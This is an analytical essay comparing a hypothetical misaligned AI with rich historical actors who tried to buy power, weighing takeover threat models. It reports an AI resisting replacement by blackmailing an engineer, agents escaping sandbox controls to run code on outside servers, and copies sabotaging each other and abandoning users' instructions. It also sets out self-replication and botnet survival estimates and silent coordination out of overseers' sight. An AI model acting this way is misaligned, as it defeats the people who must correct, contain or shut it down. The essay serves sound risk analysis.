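# How a misaligned AI differs from the wealthy private actors who tried to buy power

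## Rich private actors who bought power, and the AI compared with them

Since antiquity, rich private actors have used their wealth to buy soldiers, public offices and whole territories. They include financiers, banking families, mercenary captains, trading companies and drug traffickers. In most of the well-known cases the power did not last, because the buyer died or lost the army, or a king took the money back. Some researchers worry that a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could also gather money and use it to gain power. Is it reassuring about such an AI that great wealth rarely bought humans lasting rule?

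We can learn something about a misaligned AI from the rich people who failed to buy power, but they failed for different reasons, and each has to be considered separately. A Roman who dies in battle loses everything he has bought, whereas an AI has no single body to lose. A king can seize a merchant's warehouses because they are in his territory, and an AI's money and machines are also in some state's territory.

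The AI in this comparison is roughly as capable as a skilled human. A vastly more capable one might find routes to power that no rich human ever had, which would make historical precedent a poor guide. A *wealthy non-state actor* is a rich person, family, company or order that is not itself a government. Such an actor *stalls* when its money stops buying more power, or when it loses what the money bought.

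### Ten cases

| Actor | Dates | What the money bought | What ended it | Lasting rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Licinius Crassus, Rome | 60–53 BC | A share in the three-man alliance that dominated the Republic, then a command in Syria | Death on campaign against the Parthians | No |
| Didius Julianus, Rome | AD 193 | The imperial throne, from the emperor's own guard | The guard abandoned him; a soldier killed him after 66 days | No |
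| The Knights Templar | 1191–1312 | Castles, estates and, for under a year, the island of Cyprus | A revolt on Cyprus; later, mass arrests by the king of France | No |
| Jacques Coeur, France | c. 1440–1453 | High royal office, with the king in his debt | The king arrested him and took his property | No |
| Francesco Sforza, Milan | 1450–1466 | A mercenary army and, through it, the duchy | Nothing in his lifetime; France took Milan from his family in 1499 | **Yes** |
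| The Medici, Florence | 1434–1737 | Control over who held office, later a ducal title | Exile in 1494 and 1527, with a return each time; the ruling line died out | **Yes, for long periods** |
| Albrecht von Wallenstein, Holy Roman Empire | 1625–1634 | A huge army and several duchies | Officers of his own army killed him | No |
| The English East India Company | 1757–1858 | An army and the government of much of India | The rebellion of 1857, after which the British state took over | **Yes, for a century** |
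| Pablo Escobar, Colombia | 1982–1993 | An alternate's seat in Congress, gunmen, a prison built to his wishes | Exposure drove him out of politics; police later shot him dead | No |
| Yevgeny Prigozhin, Russia | 2014–2023 | The Wagner Group, a private army | His mutiny stopped within a day or so; he died in a plane crash two months later | No |

Sforza, the Medici and the Company count as successes. Sforza died as duke, and his son succeeded him. The Medici lost Florence twice but regained it both times. Besides money, all three relied on older sources of authority. Sforza had married the daughter of a previous duke, the early Medici worked through the republic's own offices, and the Company collected taxes in Bengal under a grant from the Mughal emperor.

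Private wealth mattered more in some of these cases than in others. Crassus was rich before he became one of the most powerful men in Rome, and Julianus more or less bought his throne outright. Sforza's main asset was his skill as a commander, and the Russian state largely funded Prigozhin's army.

The table's failure rate of seven in ten isn't a reliable estimate, because people who bought power and lost it are more likely to be remembered as buyers than those who kept it. People remember Didius Julianus because he bought an empire and lost it in little more than nine weeks. Successful buyers tend to be classified as something else. Historians treat the later Medici as grand dukes. Augustus wrote that he raised an army at his own expense at nineteen, yet few lists of rich men who bought power include him, because he became the first Roman emperor. Quiet influence is even harder to find in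 the record, since a family that pays for a few ministers' careers and never asks for a title gives a chronicler very little to write about.

Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect. Some would-be buyers presumably failed so early that nobody recorded their attempts, and counting them would lower the success rate. Nobody knows how large any of these missing groups is. Rich people who never tried to rule are evidence only of how few want to, not of how hard it is. The recorded cases are much better evidence about causes than about success rates, because we can usually tell what went wrong in each one and what allowed it to go wrong.

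### What stopped them

The most obvious way these men lost power was by dying, as Crassus did while he was still part of his alliance. Deputies could also turn on them, as Wallenstein's officers did. That was an extreme form of what economists call an *agency problem*, the risk that someone hired to act for another serves their own interest instead. Common soldiers can turn too. The guard that sold Julianus the throne did not fight for him when a rival general marched on Rome.

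A lack of trustworthy partners is harder to show in a table. Prigozhin called off his march on Moscow after a deal, and any safety it gave him lasted two months. Neither he nor the Kremlin could offer the other a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe because the promiser either can't break it or would be worse off for doing so.

The state can also confiscate the fortune, as Charles VII of France did with Coeur's, or detect the danger early. Escobar had been in Congress for about a year when a justice minister and a newspaper exposed his criminal past, which soon ended his political career.

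People may refuse to obey a ruler who bought power. The Templars bought Cyprus from Richard I of England in 1191, faced a revolt the next year and handed the island back. They had paid for it and had soldiers there, but they lacked *legitimacy*, people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, which makes them obey without being forced or paid each time.

Most of these actors fell for more than one of these reasons. Wallenstein's officers turned against him after the emperor had learned of his secret talks with the enemy and had released the army from its duty to obey him. Even if the officers had been more loyal, the emperor would still have known about the talks. Similarly, an AI that avoids one of these causes of failure may still fail because of another.

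### The AI in the comparison

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running process is called a *copy*, or instance, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. Running them takes *compute*, meaning chips and electricity.

An AI can add skilled agents in a way that a rich man could not. If Jacques Coeur wanted a second agent as good as his best one, he had to find him, pay him and hope he worked out. To get a second negotiator as good as itself, an AI needs compute to run another copy. That compute costs money, and the chips sit in a building that somebody owns. The copies are also open to *correlated failure*, in which many copies fail at once because they have the same flaw. Human agents, even brothers, are less likely to all share the same blind spot.

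The AI lacks many things that these actors had. It has no body, so it cannot stand in front of troops or physically guard anything unless it controls machines that can. It has no kin, so it cannot marry into a duke's family as Sforza did or leave a son as a hostage. It has no legal standing, so to hold property or office it would need a *front person*, a human who holds these in their own name on behalf of someone hidden. It also has no population that is used to obeying it.

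In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that individual intelligence explains much less of human power than people assume. ("X-risk" is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future.) She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the society around him, and his share of it depends on whether he has a job, a vote, an income and people who listen to him. An AI might have none of these. If it does valuable work, the wages by default go to its owner. Employers also have a reason to prefer humans wherever trust matters, because nobody can yet check what an AI's values are. In one future Grace sketches, AIs own nothing, earn nothing and meet suspicion everywhere, which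 on balance keeps them from gaining much power. The exception she gives is that AIs may be very persuasive, and people may hand them power willingly.

The question of what a rich AI could do assumes that it got past the first of these obstacles and came to control money. Grace's point about wages is a reason to doubt that this happens easily. Even if it does happen, her other points still apply. A fortune does not give the AI a vote or a reputation, and the historical actors stalled even though most of them had both.

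### When a precedent carries over

The comparison needs a rule, because it is easy to make the history support either view of AI. People who are relaxed about AI can cite nine magnates from the past as reassurance, and those who are worried can dismiss these cases by saying that an AI is nothing like a magnate.

The rule throughout is that a precedent carries over to an AI only if the AI shares the condition that caused the human actor to stall. A cause that passes this test is a *binding reason*, meaning that it would hold back an AI as well. Applying the rule involves identifying what stopped the actor, finding the underlying condition without which the actor could have carried on, and checking whether the AI is in that condition, and whether more or less deeply than the human was.

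In the fifteenth century, the king's order stopped Coeur because his houses, mines and goods were largely within reach of the king's officers and everyone knew they were his. So the question about an AI is whether officials can reach its assets and tell whose they are.

The comparison between Crassus and an AI depends on how broadly we define the condition that stopped him. "A Parthian army in Mesopotamia" is too narrow, because the precedent would then apply to no AI, and "being vulnerable" is too wide, because it is true of everything. Crassus would have been in danger in other wars too, so the definition shouldn't mention the Parthians. The relevant condition is that one man's death could end the whole enterprise.

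The rule also covers only weaknesses that humans have had, so an AI that avoids every historical cause on the list could still fail for reasons with no precedent. Unlike the Medici, an AI could be switched off by the people who made it, and a defect found in one copy could be present in all the others.

### Why companies have not taken over

Grace also makes the most direct challenge to anyone who fears an AI with money. She divides the usual argument for existential risk into three steps. First, AI systems somewhat more capable than any human will probably pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably be very bad for humans, because nobody knows how to give a system the goals they want and because most goals give some reason to control everything. Third, such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by accumulating resources over time.

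She then restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company goals that exactly match what is good for people, and one that only maximises revenue may do well for a while and then use its influence in ways that plainly harm society. A large company can also draw on far more intelligence than any one person. By the same three steps, companies should be about to end human control of the future. They do cause real trouble, but few people consider them a threat to the species.

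An argument that yields a false conclusion about companies needs repair before anyone relies on it for AI. Grace suggests some possible repairs. Companies consist of humans, who can rein them in to a degree, or companies may not be smart enough, or they may not be coherent enough because different parts pull in different directions. She says anyone who relies on such a difference must add it to the argument and show that it separates companies from AI. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but does not see how one would come to find it overwhelmingly likely.

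The argument that an AI will end up in charge because it will have money, goals and intelligence applies equally to rich people. The wealthy Roman Crassus had all three, but he died near Carrhae without ending up in charge. Anyone defending the worry about AI therefore has to explain what an AI would have that Crassus lacked.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) returns to the subject. The wiki of AI Impacts, the research group behind that list, still includes the corporation objection as a counterargument to the case about competent AI agents with bad goals. Several people have tried to answer the objection.

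The fullest attempt at an answer is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment. Part of its answer is about ability. Companies are excellent at work that can be divided into many pieces, so Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. They are much worse at work that can't be divided, such as playing Go. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better than to pick its strongest player. According to the entry, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are often strategically dumber than their own smartest employee.

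A company acts through people who have their own lives to think about. Suppose a firm could profit from assassinating a rival's chief executive. The managers who arranged it would risk prison, while most of the benefit would go to shareholders. Law and public opinion can therefore deter those managers even when the firm would profit. According to Arbital, an AI could instead act through perfectly cooperative copies of itself, which would have no personal lives to protect.

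Some of the differences Arbital lists would not apply to an AI at the level of a skilled human. Arbital describes a far stronger system, a "paperclip maximizer", the standard imaginary example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Several of the differences, such as designing new organisms or using tactics no human has imagined, depend on that strength. A human-level AI would still have no managers with private interests, and it could still run many copies of itself. Arbital assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly, but copies with identical weights can still be given different tasks. Arbital also attributes the good behaviour of companies partly to their being surrounded by other companies, governments and trading partners at least as clever as they are. A human-level AI would be in the same position, so this may not be a difference.

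AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between intelligence that comes from speed, from many minds working together, and from better thinking. Companies have many minds, but they cannot write an operating system in a minute however many programmers they hire, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity as Einstein did. The AI considered here is assumed to think about as well as a capable person, so the Einstein example does not apply to it, but the point about speed does. A system of ordinary ability that works much faster than its opponents has an advantage that Wallenstein could not have bought by hiring any number of clerks.

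Another response is that companies are not harmless. In the comments on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader holds that some companies could pose an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. A second reader asks what keeping a company in check consists of, and why it would not work on AIs. The reply is that it consists of monitoring, incentives and penalties, which weaken as the target puts more effort into finding gaps in them. Multinational companies already hire teams of accountants to shrink their tax bills, and national governments struggle to keep up. An AI could put an enormous amount of intellectual labour into finding such gaps. This seems right, but it shows only that the checks would be less effective, not that they would fail, and tax authorities can use AI as well.

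The East India Company, which had shareholders, directors and a London head office, conquered and taxed a population many times that of Britain. Its history shows that companies can seize power, but the Company was always subject to a stronger organisation, the British state. Parliament tightened its supervision of the Company in stages from 1773 and took away its governing power in 1858. If companies rarely seize power today, part of the reason may be that states do not let them keep armies.

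One could reply that the most powerful AIs should be compared with governments rather than companies, because governments are the most powerful human organisations. Governments have a much worse record than companies. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power over their own people with disastrous results. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. It is unclear whether their record as a whole supports or undermines the argument for AI risk.

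The reply does refute the reassuring claim that large, clever, goal-seeking organisations have always proved manageable. It is less useful for understanding an AI that has only money, because a government already has territory, courts, tax collectors and people in the habit of obeying it. The AI would have to acquire these or do without them. Crassus, Coeur and Escobar also had a great deal of money and no state, so they are a closer precedent for what the AI would attempt first.

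## How copying changes the risk of death, arrest and succession

### Crassus and Prigozhin

Crassus's share of power in Rome ended when he died. In 60 BC he entered an alliance with Pompey and Julius Caesar, and he had already guaranteed some of Caesar's enormous debts. Pompey had the loyalty of his veterans, and Caesar soon had an army in Gaul. Crassus wanted a military reputation to match theirs, so he took the command in Syria and invaded Parthia, the empire that ruled Mesopotamia and Iran.

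In 53 BC, Parthian mounted archers destroyed most of Crassus's army of roughly 40,000 men near Carrhae, in what is now southern Turkey. His son Publius, a capable cavalry commander, died in the battle. Crassus died shortly afterwards, when a meeting to discuss terms turned into a fight.

Crassus's family kept its standing, as his other son survived him and a grandson became consul in 30 BC. But nobody inherited his share in the alliance, because it had consisted of favours that people owed him personally and of his usefulness as a third man between Pompey and Caesar. The army went back to serving the Republic when Cassius, one of his officers, led survivors to Syria and held the province for Rome. Four years after Carrhae, Pompey and Caesar were at war. The death of Caesar's daughter, who was Pompey's wife, had already weakened their alliance the year before Crassus died.

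Prigozhin's Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. On 23 June 2023 he turned it against Russia's military leadership. His men occupied an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow until he called it off the next day, under a deal that the president of Belarus had brokered. On 23 August his jet crashed north-west of Moscow, killing him and everyone else on board. The dead included two of the people best placed to run Wagner without him: Dmitry Utkin, its military commander, and Valery Chekalov, who ran its logistics.

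Wagner had handed its heavy weapons to the regular army in July, and many of its fighters later signed up with the defence ministry or the national guard. President Putin said the government had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year before the mutiny. The government could stop those payments. In Africa, defence officials visited Wagner's clients and offered them a state-run replacement, which became the Africa Corps. Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, but it kept its name and many of its men in the Central African Republic for longer.

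Prigozhin's death explains less than Crassus's does, because the defence ministry was already trying to absorb Wagner before the mutiny. Its order that fighters sign state contracts by 1 July helped provoke the mutiny. In both cases, though, most of the assets, including soldiers and estates, outlived the one person with whom everyone had made their deals.

A well-run company can survive the death of any one leader, whereas Crassus's bid for power ended when he died. The East India Company lost governors and generals to fever and battle for a century, and it could replace them because its treaties and debts belonged to the Company rather than to any of them. An AI with many copies would depend even less on any single agent, since it could replace a lost one within minutes with another of exactly the same ability.

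### What an AI needs in place of a body

Stopping one running copy of an AI ends only that copy. Even if every copy stops, the weights can sit on a disk for years and still work as well as before. They are also cheap to store. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is a little over a terabyte and fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

A copy of an AI's weights does nothing until somebody pays for the compute to run it. *On the Loose*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that this running cost is the only limit on replication intrinsic to AI, and that most other limits will have to come from human institutions. Citing the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors, it lists what an AI would need to do to be its own master: decide for itself what to do, buy its own compute, move its weights between providers and adapt as its surroundings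 change. Some such agents might live on online piecework, but according to the essay, competition among them would likely push the pay down to subsistence level, and many would probably turn to crime.

A restarted copy also needs records, because the weights hold only what the AI learned in training. They don't contain its account passwords or the promises people made to it last week, unless someone trains the model further on that information. A copy started from the weights alone would be as skilled as the one it replaces but would know nothing about the enterprise. Backing up the records is easy, but it may be harder to persuade the people it has deals with that the new copy is the same party. That kind of personal standing was the part of Crassus's position that nobody could inherit.

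An AI whose weights are in only one place is easier to stop than a person. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so if all else had failed, someone could have found the machines and unplugged them, as Hyperdimensional points out. The agents did not try to copy their weights or find other compute.

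Some agents might spread without copying any model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses agents of this kind, which rely on a commercial model for their reasoning. Such an agent is tiny and very easy to copy, but it gives up the main advantage of copying because the company that runs the model can cut off every copy.

Arrest also works differently when there are many copies. Jailing Prigozhin in June 2023 would have taken him out of action, but seizing one server leaves an AI's other copies running. Unless the data is encrypted, however, the seizure also gives police a working copy of the AI. They can question it thousands of times under conditions they choose, something they could not do with a human prisoner.

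### Replication in tests and outside them

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, starting copies on new compute, and keeping them running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

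In May 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published much higher success rates in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Researchers told AI agents to break into another machine, put a model on it and start it running. The machines were on an isolated network and had deliberate weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Of two open-weight models from the Chinese Qwen family, the larger succeeded in 6–19% of attempts and the smaller in 33%. A successful copy could go on to attack the next machine.

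Claude's 81% came from copying Qwen's weights, because Claude cannot reach its own, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The Claude result therefore leaves out getting the weights away from Anthropic, which is probably the hardest step for a closed model. The agents were also told to replicate, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether they would try unasked. The improvement over time is still striking, since Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, managed only about 5%.

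Another team's agent found about 80% of the weaknesses in its environment and exploited about 53% of those it found, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. With the help of some ready-made tools, it then replicated in 88% of the cases where it had exploited a weakness. Failures compound over the three steps, so multiplying the figures gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

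In a report of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, examined whether an AI could run on cheap consumer devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes two main experiments. In one, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up a running AI on eight of nine types of hardware. In the other, GLM-5.2 had to spread a model across eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had left open on purpose. It reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth.

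Neither experiment showed an AI copying itself from one household device to the next. GLM-5.2 was far too big for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so none that fit on the devices could do the whole job. Anthropic projected that a small enough model, with at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), might be able to do so by the end of 2026. That projection extends a general trend in AI capability, and better models alone would not make cheap devices faster.

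Outside experts were less alarmed. One of them, O'Reilly, says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malicious software has copied itself between machines for decades. As far as he knew in May, nobody had done this in the wild with a locally run language model. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking than about an AI going out of control on its own. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less new than it seems. Tom's Hardware adds that moving files of several gigabytes between hijacked devices would create enough traffic for defenders to spot easily.

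As of early December 2026, no AI is publicly confirmed to have copied its own weights to outside hardware and kept itself running there. The closest public incident, at Hugging Face, involved no copying of weights. IBTimes UK reports that ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug, explain the November technical failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which some people suspected AI had caused.

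People have tried to build self-sustaining agents. The developers of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, said that its AI could pay its own way and reproduce without human help. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in a report summarised by Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* that agents' abilities were limited when Conway launched but have advanced considerably since. He says an agent might come to put its own survival first because someone asks it to survive, because it is given a task that never ends, or because it concludes that staying in existence is the best way to do its job.

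### The compute cost of copies

Anthropic's team used Kimwolf, a real *botnet* (a network of hijacked devices), to estimate how much an AI could do if it spread across household devices. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak. The team had tested a Google model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, on off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model was too big for one box, so 15 boxes shared a single copy. Two million devices in groups of 15 would hold about 133,000 copies.

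Each copy would be extremely slow. In the test, the 15 boxes together produced 0.39 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per second. At that rate, a copy would need about a month to produce a million tokens, which an AI agent can easily use on one long task. The whole fleet would produce about 52,000 tokens per second, which Anthropic equates to roughly 40 H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives the same figure as an upper limit. A large AI data centre can hold 100,000 such chips or more. Each copy would have the computing power of about one 3,300th of a chip.

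An AI with money could get the same computing power much more simply by renting it. An H100 typically cost two or three dollars an hour to rent in 2025, so 40 of them would cost about $700,000 to $1 million a year, which is very little for anyone hoping to buy an army. However, another company would own the chips, and the bill would be in somebody's name.

The estimate also uses a small model, whereas the AI in this comparison is about as capable as a skilled human and would probably be larger. Forty H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold at most three uncompressed copies of GLM-5.2's weights. Each copy could handle many conversations at once, but this would still be a small staff for an AI trying to run a country.

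Building the fleet would also take time. The small Qwen model needed an estimated 28–51 hours to set itself up on one of the cheap boxes, and Gemma needed 71–150 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices at the fastest of these rates would take about 6,300 years of agent time. That figure overstates the difficulty, because every new copy could help to make more. Starting from one copy, 17 doublings are enough to pass 130,000. At Gemma's speeds, that would take between seven weeks and three and a half months, on the generous assumptions that every attempt worked and nobody cleaned up any devices.

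These figures suggest that a misaligned AI would need far fewer resources to survive than to become powerful. A fleet of this kind would have "no centralized point to shut off", according to Anthropic in The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). If defenders cleaned 99% of the devices in complete groups of 15, about 1,300 copies would remain, and any of them could start again. But even at full size, the fleet would have less computing power than a small start-up can rent. Crassus, by contrast, had a great deal of power, but all of it depended on his leaving Mesopotamia alive.

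Hijacked devices can be useful to an AI even if they don't run it, because a few capable copies elsewhere could direct them to knock websites offline. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet with a lasting botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if he is right, this power to disrupt would not give an AI the offices, contracts and obedient soldiers that Crassus and Prigozhin wanted, except perhaps through extortion.

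### Replacement by a newer model

Founders who die of natural causes can still leave a succession problem. Assassins killed Francesco Sforza's son and successor in 1476, and the title passed to a seven-year-old boy. The boy's uncle Ludovico pushed the regents aside and later encouraged a French king to invade Italy. France took Milan from Ludovico in 1499.

An AI has no heir who might be too young to take over and no relatives who might try to seize power. Its copies start out with the same weights, so they have less reason to fight each other than most families do, but they are also likely to share the same flaws and fail together. The closest thing an AI has to an heir is the next model. Developers release new models every few months and eventually retire the old ones, which is how a misaligned AI that is still inside the company would ordinarily die. The new model may have different goals,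 especially if the developers noticed what was wrong with the old one and tried to train it out.

In a May 2025 test, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that was about to replace it and gave it compromising information about the engineer responsible. *AI with a survival instinct?* (American Thinker, 2025) reports that the model tried blackmail in 84% of runs when the replacement shared its values, and more often when it did not. The model thus usually resisted even when its successor would have pursued the same goals, which doesn't fit the simple theory that an AI wants to survive only to achieve its goals. But the test was highly artificial, because the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic also found extreme actions rare and hard to elicit in the finished model.

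The developer can't reach escaped copies to retire them, but they gradually fall behind because their weights stay the same while everyone else's models improve. The rise from 5% to 81% in Palisade's test happened within about a year. A copy that matched the best defenders when it escaped could be hopelessly behind two years later. Human magnates such as Crassus also grew old, but their rivals did not become several times as able with each generation.

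An escaped AI could try to keep up. The way that takes the fewest resources is to pass on what it has learned without changing its weights. Centrum.cz reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, a small model passed notes from each generation to the next, and its success rate at setting up a running AI rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. But notes can only help a model make better use of the abilities it already has. To become much more capable, the AI would have to train a new model or switch to one someone else has released.

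An AI that replaces itself with a newer model faces the same problem as a person with an unreliable heir. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that future AI systems will be able to build their own successors without human help, and warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control. But the AI doing the building could lose control too. If nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals they want, then an AI of roughly human ability probably doesn't know either, and its successor might not share its goals. It can avoid that risk by keeping its old weights, but then it falls further behind newer AIs every year.

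A misaligned AI has a reason to hurry if it expects its developers to retire it or newer models to outclass it. If it waits to gather more money and compute, its rivals may gain more than it does. Crassus also hurried. He was about sixty when he set out for Syria, wanting to match the victories of his two younger partners, and he marched into Mesopotamia with too little cavalry. An AI that moves early would be more likely to fail, and people would be more alert to another attempt after a failed one.

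## Whether copies of one AI would be more loyal than human deputies

### Wallenstein's officers and the Company's servants

Albrecht von Wallenstein was a Bohemian nobleman who raised an army on credit for Emperor Ferdinand II during the Thirty Years' War. Many of his colonels had put their own money into their regiments and hoped to earn it back. In January 1634, when Wallenstein's command looked insecure, nearly fifty officers signed a pledge at Pilsen to stand by him. They had a good financial reason to sign, since those who had invested might never recover their money if he lost his command.

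He was dead six weeks later. Ottavio Piccolomini, a general he trusted, had been reporting on him to Vienna. The emperor secretly released Wallenstein's officers from their duty to obey him, then publicly declared him a traitor, and most of the army abandoned him. He fled with a small force to Eger, a fortress town near the Bohemian border. On 25 February, soldiers under three of his own officers killed his closest companions at dinner there, and then a captain killed Wallenstein in his lodgings. The emperor rewarded the officers with land from the dead men's estates.

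Wallenstein could offer his officers money and promotion, but the emperor could offer those too, along with a pardon. Wallenstein also could not tell which of the men who had signed his pledge were comparing the two offers.

The East India Company had a slower and less bloody version of the same problem. In the early eighteenth century it paid its junior clerks about £5 a year, and they went to India mainly because they could trade there on their own account. A letter from Calcutta took roughly six months to reach London, so the directors might wait a year or more for an answer. After 1757, Company servants in Bengal claimed the Company's exemption from customs duties for their private trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco. The ruler of Bengal, Mir Qasim, protested and then abolished the duties for everybody, which removed the servants' advantage. By the summer of 1763 he and the Company were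 at war. The directors wrote to forbid the trade in February 1764, more than six months after the fighting began.

The sociologist Emily Erikson argues in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014) that private trade also helped the Company grow, because employees looking for their own profits explored new ports and spread information about markets.

A human deputy has his own life and money, and his employer sees only part of what he does. Arbital's answer to the corporation objection was that an AI could avoid these problems by acting through perfectly cooperative copies of itself.

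### Bostrom's argument about insiders

Nick Bostrom gives a reason why people who could seize power together often don't try. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines a group of 100 people, 60 of whom could take power and shut out the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could shut out the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could shut out the remaining 15. Anyone invited to join the 60 has to worry about being shut out later, so all 100 have some reason to uphold the norms that prevent the first seizure of power.

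The later rounds are unattractive because the purges leave most of the conspirators with nothing and don't raise anyone's expected share. Suppose that whoever remains divides the power equally, and that nobody knows in advance who will be in the next, smaller group. Each of the 60 starts with a sixtieth of the power. Cutting the group to 20 gives each of them a one-in-three chance of a twentieth and a two-in-three chance of nothing, so the expected share is still a sixtieth.

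According to Bostrom, an AI that is a single unified agent would not have this problem. A purge only benefits someone who cares *who* holds power. If all 60 conspirators wanted nothing except more paperclips, and each trusted the others to make them, 20 of them would gain nothing by getting rid of the other 40 and would lose their labour. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom uses the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal.

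The argument is sound for a single agent, but it does not show that many copies of one model would act as one. Copying the weights does not automatically ensure that the copies want the same outcome. Even if they do, it does not automatically let them predict what the others will do when they cannot communicate, or verify that a message came from another copy when they can.

### The same weights with different goals

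A model's behavior depends on its weights and its *context*, the text it works from. The context includes its instructions, its notes from earlier work and whatever it has just read. Two copies started with the same context are about as alike as two agents can be. But if one spends a month negotiating with a bank and the other spends it writing software, they will have different instructions and different records of what has happened. If someone trains one copy further, their weights will differ too.

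Even a goal stored in the weights may not unite the copies. "Make as many paperclips as possible" means the same thing to every copy, but "keep me running" does not, because each copy's "me" refers to itself. Two copies with that second goal are rivals if they have only one server between them.

Different instructions alone can bring copies of one AI into conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours they repeatedly sabotaged one another, disabling each other's accounts and writing scripts that kept killing the others' programs. Some disguised their own code as another agent's work.

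The researchers ran 120 such episodes for each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. So copies of the newer model were better at making peace, but they had no special loyalty that kept them from starting to fight.

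The experiment is weaker evidence about a misaligned AI with a strong goal of its own. These agents fought over tasks their users had given them, and as far as anyone knows they shared no aim that mattered more to them than the tasks. With such an aim, they might have ignored the conflicting instructions.

Loyalty might also depend on whether a model regards its copies as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) described to five open-weight models another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. Hao and Ho also asked whether the model would approve of its own shutdown if a substitute took over its work. The models approved 47% of the time when the substitute was identical and 58% when it was an unrelated AI, so they did not favour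 their own copies.

Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, none of which contained wishes or value judgements. Models trained to use "I" for their weights called the identical deployment "me" in 70% of answers. They accepted an identical substitute 74% of the time and an unrelated one 18% of the time. Models trained to use "I" for one particular running process never called the identical deployment "me", and accepted it as a substitute 11% of the time.

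The choices were hypothetical, and no model could act on them. Still, they suggest that being copies does not in itself give models any particular attitude towards one another. Training can produce solidarity or a lack of it, possibly without the developer intending either. Agents can also cooperate without sharing an identity, as two people do when they work for the same cause.

### Acting together without talking

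Copies of an AI on opposite sides of the world can exchange messages in less than a second, while the Company's directors had to rely on ships. However, an AI that hides its aims cannot always use that speed, because its copies may work inside different firms that log everything they write. If the copies stay silent to avoid detection, they must act on a guess about what the others are doing, as Company servants did while waiting for the next ship.

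People who can't communicate often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. Many people asked to meet in Paris without arranging a place would think of the Eiffel Tower. Copies of one AI ought to be good at this because the same things should stand out to all of them.

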